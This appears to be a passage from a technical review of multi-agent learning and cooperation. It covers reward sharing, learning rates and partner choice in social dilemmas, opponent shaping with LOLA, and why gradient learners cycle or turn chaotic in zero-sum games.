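In Mohamed and colleagues' experiment with seven agents in Harvest, inequity-averse learners either almost stopped harvesting or fined one another, and their total reward was −1,935. Hughes and colleagues had found that the same kind of reward improved results in Harvest. The two experiments used different learning algorithms, weights and numbers of agents, so the form of the reward does not determine the result on its own.

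### Sharing rewards

Agents can also give away part of their payoffs, as in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023), where each agent keeps a share s and divides the rest equally among the others. With two agents, this gives the same objective as the altruistic reward with w = 1 − s. Cooperation is therefore dominant in the donation game when each agent keeps less than b/(b + c), or two thirds, of its payoff.

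The smallest transfer that works depends on who affects whom. Suppose three players sit in a circle, and each can either take 1 or give 3 to the next player. If they split their transfers equally between the other two, each can keep at most 60% of their reward, because half of each player's transfers go to someone who cannot help them. If they transfer reward only to the player who can help them, each can keep 75%. In another version, cooperating gives 1.5 to each of the other two players. The limit then stays at 60% however the players direct their transfers, because everyone depends on everyone else.

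These limits come from simple games with known payoffs. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated the limits for seven neural-network learners in versions of Harvest and Cleanup. They first trained the agents to be selfish, then gradually lowered the share of its reward that each agent kept, in stages, with five runs per game. The table shows the group's average total reward near the point where that reward recovered.

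| Share each agent keeps | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 |

They put the limit between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup. In one recorded Cleanup run, an agent cleaned full-time. It harvested no apples but still received a share of everyone else's, unlike the cleaners in Mohamed and colleagues' experiment, who received no reward for cleaning.

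The researchers also trained new groups from agents that had learned the game alone. In both games, agents that kept as much of their own reward as the estimated limit allowed did better than agents with a full team reward, probably because an agent with a larger stake in its own results can more easily tell which of its actions helped. Groups that kept slightly more than the limit also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. The limit therefore reflects how much sharing is needed to get agents to abandon established selfish behaviour, and agents without that history may need less.

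A third game produced the clearest evidence that reward design alone does not decide which strategy is learned. Five agents could eat red mushrooms, which give a reward of 1 to the eater, or green ones, which give a reward of 2 split among everyone, and eating either kind makes more of that kind grow. Sharing rewards did not help, because even a selfish agent gains in the long run from eating green mushrooms and letting the others eat the extra ones that grow. Selfish agents trained in a full group from the start did not learn this and ate almost only red mushrooms. With the same game and objective, selfish agents trained alone at first and then in gradually larger groups learned to eat more green ones.

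### When agents have different owners

A company that runs a fleet of robots can give all of them whatever reward it likes. Willis and colleagues (2023) object that changing rewards is harder when agents have separate owners, because an owner who wants high payoffs may have no reason to accept an altered reward.

Suppose two owners each choose whether their agent will be selfish or altruistic, with w = 0.4, and the agents then learn to play the donation game. Altruistic agents learn to cooperate and selfish ones learn to defect, so the owners' choice of agent is itself a donation game. Each owner does better with a selfish agent, whatever the other chooses.

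Agents may also not know each other's rewards. Mohamed and colleagues point out that makers of self-driving cars have no reason to tell each other their cars' objectives. In the researchers' method, each agent learns to predict its own reward, then uses the same predictor to estimate other agents' rewards from what it sees them do. In Escape Room and Cleanup, this worked about as well as knowing the true rewards. But the method does not give an owner any reason to make its agent take those rewards into account.

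Willis and colleagues reply that owners can agree to share payoffs by contract. Signing is safe if the contract takes effect only when both owners sign. An owner who signs earns 1 if the other signs too, and otherwise earns 0, the same as with no contract. Such a contract requires payoffs in a currency that both owners value equally and a way to enforce the agreement, such as a court or a program that makes the payments automatically.

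With more than two owners, some may be tempted to stay out of a contract. Suppose each of three players either keeps 1 or gives 1.5 to each of the others. If all three sign, they earn 3 each. If only two sign, they still cooperate and earn 1.5 each, while the outsider earns 4. The two could threaten to cancel their contract unless the third joins, but they would then earn only 1 each, so the third owner has little reason to believe them.

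## The view that the outcome depends on how agents meet and learn

If owners refuse to have their agents' rewards altered, a designer can still change how the agents meet and how fast they learn. Depending on these conditions, the same payoffs and selfish objective in a repeated game can lead to almost complete defection or almost complete cooperation.

### Why pairs of selfish learners usually defect

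Take two agents with reactive strategies. Call q, the chance of cooperating after the partner defects, an agent's forgiveness, and r = p − q its reciprocity. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of rounds in which agents 1 and 2 cooperate over the long run. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection, and with a probability r₂ higher after a cooperation, so

x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁.

Agent 1's payoff per round is bx₂ − cx₁. Substituting for x₂ gives

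bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁.

Agent 1 has no control over the first part, so whatever its strategy, it gains by cooperating more only when r₂ exceeds c/b, the threshold introduced earlier.

A gradient learner also needs to know how much to change p and how much to change q. The slopes that Wolfe and Plotkin derive can be rearranged as

slope for p₁ = (br₂ − c)x₂/(1 − r₁r₂),
slope for q₁ = (br₂ − c)(1 − x₂)/(1 − r₁r₂).

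An agent uses p after its partner cooperates and q after its partner defects, so the effect of p is proportional to x₂ and the effect of q is proportional to 1 − x₂. A learner facing a partner that nearly always defects therefore quickly lowers q, its forgiveness, but barely changes p.

These slopes help to explain why one reciprocating agent usually cannot lead a pair to cooperate. Suppose c/b is one half, agent A has p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, and agent B cooperates 10% of the time whatever A does. A's reciprocity is 0.8, so B gains by cooperating more. But A cooperates in only 18% of rounds, so B's q rises more than four times as fast as its p. B is mostly learning to cooperate after A defects, which makes B's reciprocity negative and gives A even more reason to defect. If both agents follow their slopes in small steps, B's q climbs to about one half before A's reciprocity drops below the threshold,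 after which both learn to defect.

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 1,000 isolated pairs with random starting strategies and a little noise in each update. By step 1,240, agents in 98.9% of the pairs cooperated less than 5% of the time, and the rest stayed near full cooperation. When starting strategies are spread evenly over all values of p and q, both agents begin with a reciprocity above one half in only about one pair in 64.

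How much two agents cooperate at the start is a poor predictor of how much they will cooperate after learning. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin point out that two unconditional cooperators will learn to defect, while two tit-for-tat players will continue to cooperate. Both pairs cooperate fully at first, but they differ in reciprocity, which is 0 for unconditional cooperators and 1 for tit-for-tat players.

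### Why imitators cycle

Populations that copy successful strategies often fail in a different way, by reaching cooperation and then losing it. In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied finite populations with three strategies: always defect, tit-for-tat and always cooperate. With selection and occasional mutation, the population cycled from always defect to tit-for-tat to always cooperate, and back to always defect.

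Baek and colleagues explain that a tit-for-tat player earns about as much as the defectors around it, because they can hardly exploit it, and earns more whenever it meets another tit-for-tat player. In a population of 100, a single tit-for-tat mutant takes over from defectors with probability 0.013, slightly above the 0.01 expected by chance alone. Once tit-for-tat is common, unconditional cooperators do better than tit-for-tat players because they do not retaliate after mistakes, but defectors can then exploit these cooperators.

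Imhof and colleagues found that the population can spend nearly all its time at tit-for-tat, even though equilibrium analysis alone would have predicted always defect, the only strict Nash equilibrium among the three strategies.

The cycles don't seem to depend on having only three strategies. In the simulations in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, cooperation typically starts to break down when a neutral mutant, which earns the same as the residents, spreads by chance. A third strategy that could not have invaded the original population can then invade. García and van Veelen found that such indirect invasions made up more than 80% of the transitions in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

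### Two populations that differ only in their learning rates

Wolfe and Plotkin placed 2,500 selfish gradient learners in one population. At each step, every agent played the repeated donation game against every other agent and calculated how its average payoff would change with p and q. All the agents then simultaneously adjusted their p and q in the direction that raised their own payoff fastest. The benefit was b = 1 and the cost was c = 0.5, so cooperating more raised an agent's payoff against partners with a reciprocity above one half. The starting values of p and q were random and spread evenly between 0.001 and 0.999.

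The two populations differed only in how fast their members learned:

| | Same learning rate | Different learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rates | All 0.2 | Spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.39 |
| Length of the run | 15,000 steps | 25,000 steps |
| Strategy approached | Always defect | Generous tit-for-tat |
| Payoff per round at that strategy | 0.0005 | 0.499 |

Full cooperation would give a payoff of almost 0.5 per round, so the second population ended close to the best possible result. An infinite-population version of the model, which uses a discrete form of the transport equation, produced the same two outcomes.

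Both populations became less cooperative at first. The initial strategies were random, so the average reciprocity was zero and every agent gained by lowering both p and q. Fast learners became defectors before the slow learners' strategies had changed much. The slow learners then faced mostly defectors, and against defectors forgiveness (q) falls up to 999 times as fast as p. An agent with a learning rate of 0.01 and a forgiveness of 0.5 would lose its forgiveness in about 100 steps against constant defectors, while its p would fall by only about 0.0005. Slow learners that started with a high p could therefore keep most of it.

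Eventually every agent's forgiveness reached the minimum of 0.001, so the agents differed only in their reciprocity. At this point, average reciprocity was higher in the population with a common learning rate. The population with different learning rates had more agents playing always defect, but its most reciprocal agents were more reciprocal than any in the other population.

These few agents matter because they strongly reinforce one another. When two highly reciprocal agents meet, a small increase in one agent's cooperation raises the other's, which raises the first agent's again. The small denominator 1 − r₁r₂ in the slopes reflects this feedback. The table below applies Wolfe and Plotkin's formula to a simplified population in which some agents share a given reciprocity and the rest always defect. It shows how common the reciprocating agents must be before each group gains by becoming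 more reciprocal.

| Reciprocity of the reciprocating agents | Share needed for them to become more reciprocal | Share needed for the defectors to do so |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 56% | 76% |
| 0.75 | 18% | 53% |
| 0.90 | 2% | 40% |

Agents with a reciprocity of 0.9 can raise each other's reciprocity even if they make up only one in 40 agents. Defectors start to become more reciprocal too once reciprocating agents are a large minority. A population with low average reciprocity can therefore recover as long as a few of its members remain very reciprocal.

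To test when the learning rates mattered, Wolfe and Plotkin switched them after all the agents had lost their forgiveness. The population that began with different rates still reached generous tit-for-tat when every agent was given the same, sufficiently low rate, and the population that began with a common rate still ended up defecting when its agents were given different rates. The differences in rate had their effect earlier, by preserving reciprocity during the initial collapse.

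### From tit-for-tat to generous tit-for-tat

By about step 4,500, the population with different learning rates had many agents close to tit-for-tat. Their reciprocity was above one half, so their partners gained by cooperating more. An agent whose p is at its maximum can cooperate more only by becoming more forgiving, which lowers its own reciprocity. The population settles at a forgiveness of 0.499, where reciprocity is one half, equal to c/b, and a partner earns the same whatever it does. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that this is the only resting point for a population in which every agent has the maximum p.

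Every agent had reached the maximum p by step 5,800, with an average forgiveness of 0.41. As average forgiveness approached one half, some of the most forgiving agents began to lower their p and exploit the others. The rest became slightly less forgiving, which made exploitation less rewarding, and all but one of the exploiters returned to the maximum p. The last one had not returned by the end of the run, but it had almost reached generous tit-for-tat after ten billion more updates in a continuation with a weighted sample of 125 agents and learning rates a hundred times higher.

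The theory explains the outcome of defection more completely than the outcome of cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin proved a condition under which an unforgiving population must end up always defecting, and the population with a common learning rate met it by step 1,900. They also proved a condition for reaching tit-for-tat, but it applies only if the agents' forgiveness stays at its minimum. The population with different rates became more forgiving before it met that condition, so the evidence for its cooperative outcome comes from simulation.

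### Recovering from shocks

Generous tit-for-tat is an easily disturbed rest point because its reciprocity is exactly at the threshold, c/b. If all agents become slightly more forgiving, their reciprocity falls below c/b and each gains by cooperating less. When Wolfe and Plotkin raised every agent's forgiveness by one millionth, a population whose agents shared a learning rate moved back towards defection, while one whose agents had different rates recovered. They also proved that agents with identical strategies and a common, moderate learning rate can never return to generous tit-for-tat after such a shift.

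They then tested larger and less regular shocks in 500 populations with a common learning rate and 500 with different rates. In each population of 250 agents, they moved a random share of the agents by up to 0.01 from generous tit-for-tat, in random directions. No agent regained the maximum p when the learning rates were the same, but every agent did when they differed. Slow learners again kept their reciprocity long enough for the others to return.

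Random noise in learning can also lead a population to cooperate. When Wolfe and Plotkin added a small amount to every update, a population with a common learning rate settled near generous tit-for-tat. The isolated pairs described above also had noisy updates, but nearly all of them defected. This suggests that noise helps by creating variety within a population, although the comparison is not exact because the pairs had less noise and a lower learning rate.

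Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 25 populations at each of many combinations of b/c and spread in learning rates. Cooperation was more common when the benefit was larger or learning rates varied more, but at some values of b/c even the widest spread did not produce cooperation. With 10 agents, the results were mixed across much of this range, while with 1,000 there was a sharp boundary between settings that led to cooperation and those that led to defection.

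The main limitation is that these populations started with strategies of every kind. Different learning rates can preserve reciprocity but cannot create it, so they would not help an engineer who trains copies of a single defecting agent. The agents also calculate exact slopes against the whole population, while a realistic learner would meet only a sample of it. Wolfe and Plotkin do not know how sampling would change the outcome. They also left out strategies that depend on an agent's own last move, some of which can extort a partner.

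### Brief encounters

McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin gave every agent the same learning rate and varied how long partners stayed together. Their 1,000 agents used memory-one strategies in a prisoner's dilemma where each agent received a payoff of 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 5 and the cooperator received 0. In each encounter, two agents played about 10,000 rounds, and each then adjusted its strategy by one small gradient step against that partner. In one condition the same two agents met every time, and in the other the researchers randomly re-paired all the agents before every encounter.

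The average payoff in the stable pairs settled slightly above 1, because only a few pairs learned to cooperate. With random partners, the average fell at first, then rose to 3, with everyone cooperating. A simpler learner, which tried a nearby strategy and kept it if it did better against the current partner, also did very well with random partners.

The sequence resembles the one in Wolfe and Plotkin's population. Most agents moved towards defection, but some stayed near tit-for-tat. Once defection was widespread, the agents near tit-for-tat gained by becoming more cooperative and forgiving, and their reciprocity then gave the others a reason to cooperate. In a stable pair, by contrast, a reciprocating agent whose partner defects never meets another agent like itself.

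The two studies seem to disagree about whether a common learning rate leads to defection. Chance in the pairings does not fully explain the difference, because the payoff also rose nearly to 3 when McAvoy and colleagues solved an equation for an infinite population with reactive strategies, in which only the average step over all partners matters. But their game had different payoffs from Wolfe and Plotkin's, and their main starting distribution contained more strategies with probabilities near 0 and 1, including more that resembled tit-for-tat. A common learning rate may therefore lead to defection only when too little reciprocity remains after the early collapse.

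Random partners can even help agents coordinate. In another version of the game, mutual cooperation gave each agent a reward of 3, but two agents that took turns defecting would average 4 each. Stable pairs mostly learned to defect. When the researchers drew partners from larger groups, the agents learned to cooperate and, in the largest groups, to take turns.

But brief encounters do not always help. In a version of the battle of the sexes, two agents do best when one follows its own preference and the other gives way. Stable pairs quickly settled into these roles and came close to the best average payoff, while agents with changing partners struggled to coordinate. Small groups also gave unreliable results in the prisoner's dilemma, and a population that starts by always defecting keeps defecting however its members are paired.

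### Noise from learning by trial and error

The gradient learners above calculate their gradients exactly, while most reinforcement learners estimate the value of an action from the rewards they receive. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2022) found that errors in these estimates can help two learners that always play each other to cooperate.

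Their agents remember what both did in the last round and estimate the long-run value of cooperating and defecting in each of the four possible situations. They usually take the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes choose at random. With little random exploration, three strategies can be stable when both agents use them:

- always defect;
- grim trigger, here meaning that an agent cooperates only after both cooperated;
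- win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after both cooperated and also after both defected.

Win-stay, lose-shift supports cooperation reliably, while grim trigger does not. If one of two win-stay, lose-shift players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then both return to cooperating. After the same mistake, two grim-trigger players would keep defecting until random choices happened to make them both cooperate in the same round.

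Barfuss and Meylahn measured how often the learners reached win-stay, lose-shift from random starting estimates.

| What the agents learn from | Share reaching win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|
| Exact values, with a complete revision at each update | At most 1.6% |
| Exact values, with small steps | At most 40–50% |
| Samples of a few thousand rounds | Over 80% |

When agents learn from exact values, their starting estimates alone determine the outcome. Learning from samples introduces errors that can push them from one strategy to another. The shares of runs at always defect and grim trigger rose at first and then fell, while the share at win-stay, lose-shift kept growing. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that noise moves agents away from the first two strategies more easily than from the third. They did not prove this, but it would explain why more accurate information made cooperation less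 likely.

Noise cannot stabilise cooperation if the payoffs rule it out. When exploration is rare, win-stay, lose-shift is stable only if the discount factor exceeds T − 1, where T is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, with payoffs scaled so that mutual cooperation yields 1 and mutual defection yields 0. In the donation game, T − 1 equals c/(b − c). With b = 2 and c = 1, this is 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. One of the two games Barfuss and Meylahn simulated is equivalent to a donation game with b = 5c, where the discount factor only has to exceed one quarter.

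The agents' own settings also affect the outcome. Cooperation was low when agents explored 30% of the time, and learning was slow when they explored very little. Learners that updated after every round needed about a million rounds to reach high cooperation, compared with about 100,000 for those that updated after each batch. Stopping an experiment early could therefore make it look as if these learners do not cooperate. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* maps the results for two learners in a prisoner's dilemma. Changing only the learning rate and the weight on future rewards moves the pair between high cooperation, low cooperation and full defection.

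### Choosing partners

Agents may also be able to leave their partners. Russell and colleagues studied softmax gradient learners with no memory, each of which cooperates with a fixed probability until its next update. Under a rule called out-for-tat, two agents stay together only if both cooperated. Otherwise, the learning agent gets a random new partner.

The incentive to cooperate is easy to work out for two rounds. Let y be the partner's probability of cooperating and μ the population average. If an agent cooperates in the first round, it keeps its partner with probability y and otherwise draws a new one. The chance that its partner cooperates in the second round is therefore the average of

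y² + (1 − y)μ,

which equals μ plus the variance of y across the population. If the agent defects in the first round, that chance is just μ. Cooperating in the first round therefore costs c and brings b times the variance in the second. Cooperating in the second round costs c and brings nothing, because no round follows. Added over the two rounds, the incentive to cooperate is

b × variance − 2c.

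Without variety in the population, a new partner is no worse than the old one, so an agent gains nothing by keeping its partner.

The variance of a probability can't exceed one quarter, which it reaches when half the agents always cooperate and half never do. The incentive can therefore be positive only if b is more than 8c. Russell and colleagues require only that b exceed 4c, which is not enough by their own formula. At b = 5c, for example, the incentive is at most 1.25c − 2c, which is negative.

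The requirement is less strict in longer episodes because an agent can keep a good partner for many rounds. Suppose half the population always cooperates and half never does. If an agent cooperates early in a long episode and continues to cooperate, the early act adds a total of almost b/2 to its later benefits. That act therefore increases the agent's total reward when b is somewhat above 2c.

The reverse rule, under which agents stay together only when both defected, works just as well over two rounds. A defector then risks getting stuck with another defector, and the incentive to cooperate is again b times the variance minus 2c. Russell and colleagues proved that populations whose members always stay with their partners, or always switch, move to full defection on average. Always staying together doesn't help because the agents have no memory and cannot respond to what their partners do.

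Out-for-tat produced cooperation in the simulations, but cooperators gave up very little (b = 3 and c = 0.1). Even so, the population in the main experiment started with a variance of only 0.05, so the initial incentive to cooperate was 3 × 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.05. On average, agents should at first have learned to defect, yet a cluster of cooperators formed. Learning noise probably spread out the agents' strategies until the variance was high enough to make the incentive positive.

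A further experiment supports this explanation. Russell and colleagues started every agent at a 50% chance of cooperating, so the initial variance was zero. Under out-for-tat, raising the learning rate was enough to produce a cluster of cooperators, because larger steps made the agents' strategies diverge faster.

### Shaping the partner's learning

The learners described so far treat their partners' strategies as fixed when they calculate an update. In opponent shaping, an agent also accounts for how its behaviour will affect what its partner learns. The best-known method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017.

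Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' strategies, and v₁ and v₂ their expected payoffs. An ordinary gradient learner increases v₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner increases

v₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂v₂.

Here ∇₂ means the slopes with respect to agent 2's parameters, so Δθ₂ is the step that agent 2 would take as an ordinary gradient learner with learning rate η. Bouteiller and colleagues write out the resulting update, using a first-order approximation:

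∇₁v₁ + η(∇₁∇₂v₁)ᵀ∇₂v₂ + η(∇₁∇₂v₂)ᵀ∇₂v₁.

The term ∇₁v₁ is the ordinary gradient. The middle term takes the partner's next step as given and measures how agent 1 can change that step's effect on agent 1's payoff. The last term measures how agent 1 can change the step itself, weighted by the step's effect on agent 1's payoff.

In the one-round donation game, both extra terms are zero. Agent 2 loses c by cooperating, whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 cannot influence what agent 2 learns. In the repeated game, agent 1 can influence what agent 2 learns by reciprocating.

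Suppose b = 2 and c = 1, and both agents have p = q = 0.5, so that each cooperates half the time regardless of what the other does. The updates to agent 1's strategy are then:

| | Change in p | Change in q |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| LOLA's extra terms | +2.5η | −2.5η |

An ordinary learner lowers p and q equally and moves towards always defecting. The extra terms move agent 1 towards tit-for-tat by making it more willing to cooperate after cooperation (p) and less willing after defection (q). If η is above 0.2, they outweigh the ordinary decrease in p, so p rises. Agent 1 is still selfish, but it gives up some payoff now because a reciprocal strategy will teach its partner to cooperate.

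To calculate this update, a LOLA learner needs its partner's payoffs, strategy and learning rate. It also assumes that the partner is an ordinary gradient learner, which is false when two LOLA learners play each other.

McAvoy and colleagues note that work on such methods also usually assumes stable pairs. An agent that teaches a partner it will never meet again gives up some of its own reward, and the benefit goes to whoever meets that partner next.

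## Do learners settle where evolutionary theory predicts?

Wolfe and Plotkin's selfish learners ended up at one strategy or another, but nothing guarantees that learners will settle. If learners behave like an evolving population, evolutionary theory makes two predictions about where they should end up. The first is that an evolutionarily stable strategy attracts any population that starts near it. The second is that any stable rest point of the replicator equation is a Nash equilibrium. To see why, suppose a population rests at a point where some unused action would earn more than the average. Once a few individuals take up that action, its share grows and the population moves away, so the point was not stable.

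In practice, whether learners settle where evolutionary theory predicts depends less on the learning rule than on how many separate strategies are changing at once and how large their steps are. Learners should match both predictions if learning is a form of selection, but gradient learners might settle elsewhere if optimisation is a different process.

### One strategy learning against itself

*On the Evolutionary Dynamics of Soft-Max Policy Gradient in Multi-Agent Games* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) studies the equation that a softmax policy gradient learner follows on average when its steps are small. If the opponent never changes and there is a single best reply, a learner that starts with some probability on every action always converges to that reply. Its shortfall in payoff shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to time.

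The path may start in the wrong direction, as in the earlier example where the best action began with a probability of 5% and at first became even less likely. Bernasconi and colleagues worked out exactly which starting points have this problem. No starting point has it when there are two actions, and starting with equal probabilities avoids it for any number of actions. But in a zero-sum game whose only equilibrium uses every action, an opponent can make any other starting point bad by choosing the right strategy. A hostile opponent can therefore slow the learner down a great deal, although it cannot stop the learner by playing a fixed strategy.

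They then let the learner play against a copy of itself, so that one strategy describes both sides, as in the standard model of a single evolving population. They proved that an evolutionarily stable strategy that uses every action is an attractor under softmax gradient learning, just as it is under the replicator equation.

Hawk-dove is a simple case. Hawks earn more than doves when the share of hawks is below one half, and less when it is above. With two actions, both processes favour whichever action earns more, so both lead to the half-and-half mixture.

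The theorem does not cover strategies that never use some actions, such as always defecting, but a strict equilibrium also attracts gradient learners that start near it. Near the equilibrium, the best reply is already the most common action, and Bernasconi and colleagues' analysis of fixed opponents implies that its odds against every other action keep rising. The first prediction therefore holds under optimisation as well as selection, at least for a single strategy and small steps.

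### Two learners and the volume argument

In hawk-dove, the mixture that attracts a single population is unstable when two separate agents learn against each other. If both agents play hawk half the time, neither has a reason to change. But if agent 1 plays hawk with probability 0.51 and agent 2 with probability 0.49, agent 1 does slightly better as a hawk and agent 2 does slightly better as a dove. Each agent's shift strengthens the other's incentive to keep shifting, until one always plays hawk and the other always plays dove.

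Bernasconi and colleagues proved that no fully mixed equilibrium can attract two separate softmax gradient learners, whatever the game. The argument tracks a small cloud of starting points around the equilibrium, where each point is a pair of strategies. It is simplest for the replicator equation:

1. If the equilibrium attracted every nearby point, the cloud would shrink towards a single point and its volume would fall towards zero.
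2. The volume changes only if the speed of some coordinate depends on that coordinate's own value. The cloud stretches if points further out move outwards faster, and shrinks if they move back faster.
3. Use each agent's log-odds, log(x/(1 − x)), as its coordinate. Under the replicator equation, the log-odds change at a speed equal to the action's payoff advantage, which depends only on what the other agent does.
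4. No coordinate's speed depends on its own value, so the volume stays constant and the cloud cannot shrink to a point.

In the hawk-dove pair, the average of the two hawk probabilities approaches one half near the mixture at the same rate as the difference between them grows. The cloud therefore becomes longer and thinner, but its area stays the same.

For the softmax gradient, step 3 fails because the speed of the log-odds also contains the factor 2x(1 − x). This can be fixed by giving more weight to the volume of regions where the learners move slowly. With two actions each, the weight 1/[x²(1 − x)²y²(1 − y)²] keeps the total weighted volume constant. The proof in Bernasconi and colleagues' 2022 paper omits the squares, which works for the replicator equation but leaves a remainder for the softmax gradient. With m actions each, the weight's denominator is the product of all the probabilities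 raised to the power 1 + 2/m, so the theorem still holds.

The weighted volume is infinite near the edges, so two learners can still converge to an equilibrium there, such as one hawk and one dove. But in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors the only equilibrium is fully mixed, and the 2025 journal version concludes that the dynamics cannot converge in such games.

This result is consistent with the selection view. Economists had already proved the same result for the replicator equation with two populations, and Bernasconi and colleagues adapted that proof. The result appears to contradict evolutionary theory only if one applies the theory's prediction for a single population to two separate learners.

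### Why learners circle in zero-sum games

In matching pennies, let x be the probability that the matching player shows heads and y the probability that its opponent does. With small steps, each learning rule keeps a certain quantity constant:

- the replicator equation conserves x(1 − x) · y(1 − y);
- the softmax gradient conserves 1/[x(1 − x)] + 1/[y(1 − y)].

Suppose the matching player starts at 80% heads and its opponent at 50%. The second quantity is then 10.25, but it is 8 at the equilibrium, so the gradient learners can never reach the equilibrium. The opponent begins to show more tails, the matching player follows, and the opponent then turns back towards heads. Under both rules, the matching player swings between 80% and 20% heads forever.

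Learners that take larger steps do worse. Garrido-Merchán ran multiplicative weights on rock-paper-scissors with a step size of 0.1, starting one player at probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and the other at 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. Over 2,000 steps, the distance from equilibrium, measured as the sum of the two players' Kullback-Leibler divergences from equal probabilities, rose from 0.036 to 1.20. This sum is zero at equilibrium and about 2.2 when both players always choose a single action. The first player's probability of rock drifted from 0.40 to 0.138.

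The time average of play still approached the equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, the total that the two players could gain by replying optimally to each other's average play equals the sum of their average regrets. Multiplicative weights keeps regret low, so it also keeps the averages close to equilibrium. (With a fixed step size, the standard guarantee allows a small error in proportion to the step.)

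The gap between the current strategy and the average is even wider in fictitious play, in which each player makes the best reply to how often the other has played each move so far. In Garrido-Merchán's simulation of matching pennies, both players had shown heads 50.25% of the time after 20,000 rounds. But in each round, both players chose their side of the coin with certainty, so an opponent who knew that choice could have been sure of winning.

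An engineer who trains two such agents and keeps the final versions may therefore keep a poor strategy, even though the average strategy over training is nearly optimal. The engineer can't detect this from the score during training, because the two players' strategies rotate together and neither gains a lasting lead.

Outside zero-sum games, low regret guarantees only that average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no agent would have gained by committing in advance to one fixed action. This need not be a Nash equilibrium, because the agents' actions may be correlated in ways that independent strategies could not produce.

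### Smaller steps and look-ahead steps

A smaller step does not stop the outward spiral. Suppose one agent chooses a number x and receives xy, while the other chooses y and receives −xy. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. The first agent's slope is y and the second's is −x, so an ordinary gradient step of size η gives

x ← x + ηy, y ← y − ηx.

With infinitely small steps, the pair moves around a circle. A finite step follows a tangent to the circle, so it lands outside. With step size η, each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²), which is always greater than 1. With η = 0.1, a pair that starts at (1, 1) moves from a distance of 1.41 to 3.83 in 200 steps. With η = 0.01, the same amount of learning takes 2,000 steps, and the distance still grows to 1.56.

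A look-ahead step, known as the extragradient method, does work. The agents first take a trial step, calculate their slopes at the trial point, and then apply those slopes from where they started. With η = 0.1, the first update is:

| | Ordinary step | Look-ahead step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Trial point | – | (1.1, 0.9) |
| Slopes used | 1 and −1 | 0.9 and −1.1 |
| New point | (1.1, 0.9) | (1.09, 0.89) |
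| Distance from equilibrium, initially 1.414 | 1.421 | 1.407 |

The slopes at the trial point are turned slightly inwards because they reflect where the other agent is heading. The distance falls to 0.52 over 200 steps. A version that needs less computation reuses the previous slopes instead of calculating new ones, and has much the same effect. Garrido-Merchán also finds that when one of the two agents uses opponent shaping, the distance shrinks at almost the same rate as with the look-ahead step, which makes sense because the shaping agent also anticipates the other's next move.

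Another remedy, which Bowling and Veloso introduced in 2002, is to learn slowly when winning and quickly when losing. In games with two agents and two actions, this makes the agents' strategies spiral inward instead of circling in closed orbits.

These methods are the clearest case of optimisation differing from selection, because an optimiser with a small correction reaches the equilibrium that strategies only circle under the replicator equation. The guarantee for look-ahead steps covers only zero-sum games and a related class called monotone games, in which the pull towards equilibrium outweighs the rotation.

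### Chaos

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found that a slight change to rock-paper-scissors can stop learners from following a regular, predictable cycle. They gave one player a payoff of ε for a tie and the other −ε, so the game remained zero-sum, and simulated two learners that follow the replicator equation.

With ε = 0, every path they examined was regular. They then measured how fast nearby paths separate. With ε = 0.25, three of the five starting points they list led to chaos, and with ε = 0.5, four did. In the fastest case at ε = 0.25, small differences grew by about 4.9% per unit of time. At that rate, an error of one part in a million in the starting strategies would make a prediction useless after roughly 280 units of time. Regular and chaotic starting points lie so close together that one cannot tell in advance whether a path will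 be regular or chaotic.

Chaos makes the agents in this game unpredictable, but each player's long-run average payoff is still the same as at the equilibrium. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes a more worrying kind of chaos. The agents in its model have closely aligned interests and learn with fixed step sizes. They fail to coordinate, use shared resources inefficiently, and receive less than the equilibrium payoff even on average.

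Sato and colleagues also argue that chaos may be harder to escape than a cycle. An opponent who notices a regular cycle can predict the next move and exploit it, so cycles should not last long between clever players. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach the equilibrium or become chaotic.

Forgetting does not guarantee convergence, even though the mutation term in Q-learning pulls strategies back from the edges. Sato and Crutchfield studied rock-paper-scissors with learners whose memories decay and found a stable equilibrium, a repeating cycle or chaos, depending on the payoffs for ties. With a decay rate of 0.01 for each player, the volume of a cloud of starting points shrinks by about 4% per unit of time, so the volume argument no longer rules out convergence. But the cloud can collapse onto a loop or a tangled set with no volume instead of a point.

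Garrido-Merchán lists entropy regularisation, which adds the same kind of mutation term, as converging in all games. Sato and Crutchfield give counterexamples in which the term is weak. Learning does converge when the term is strong enough, as at the high temperatures described earlier.

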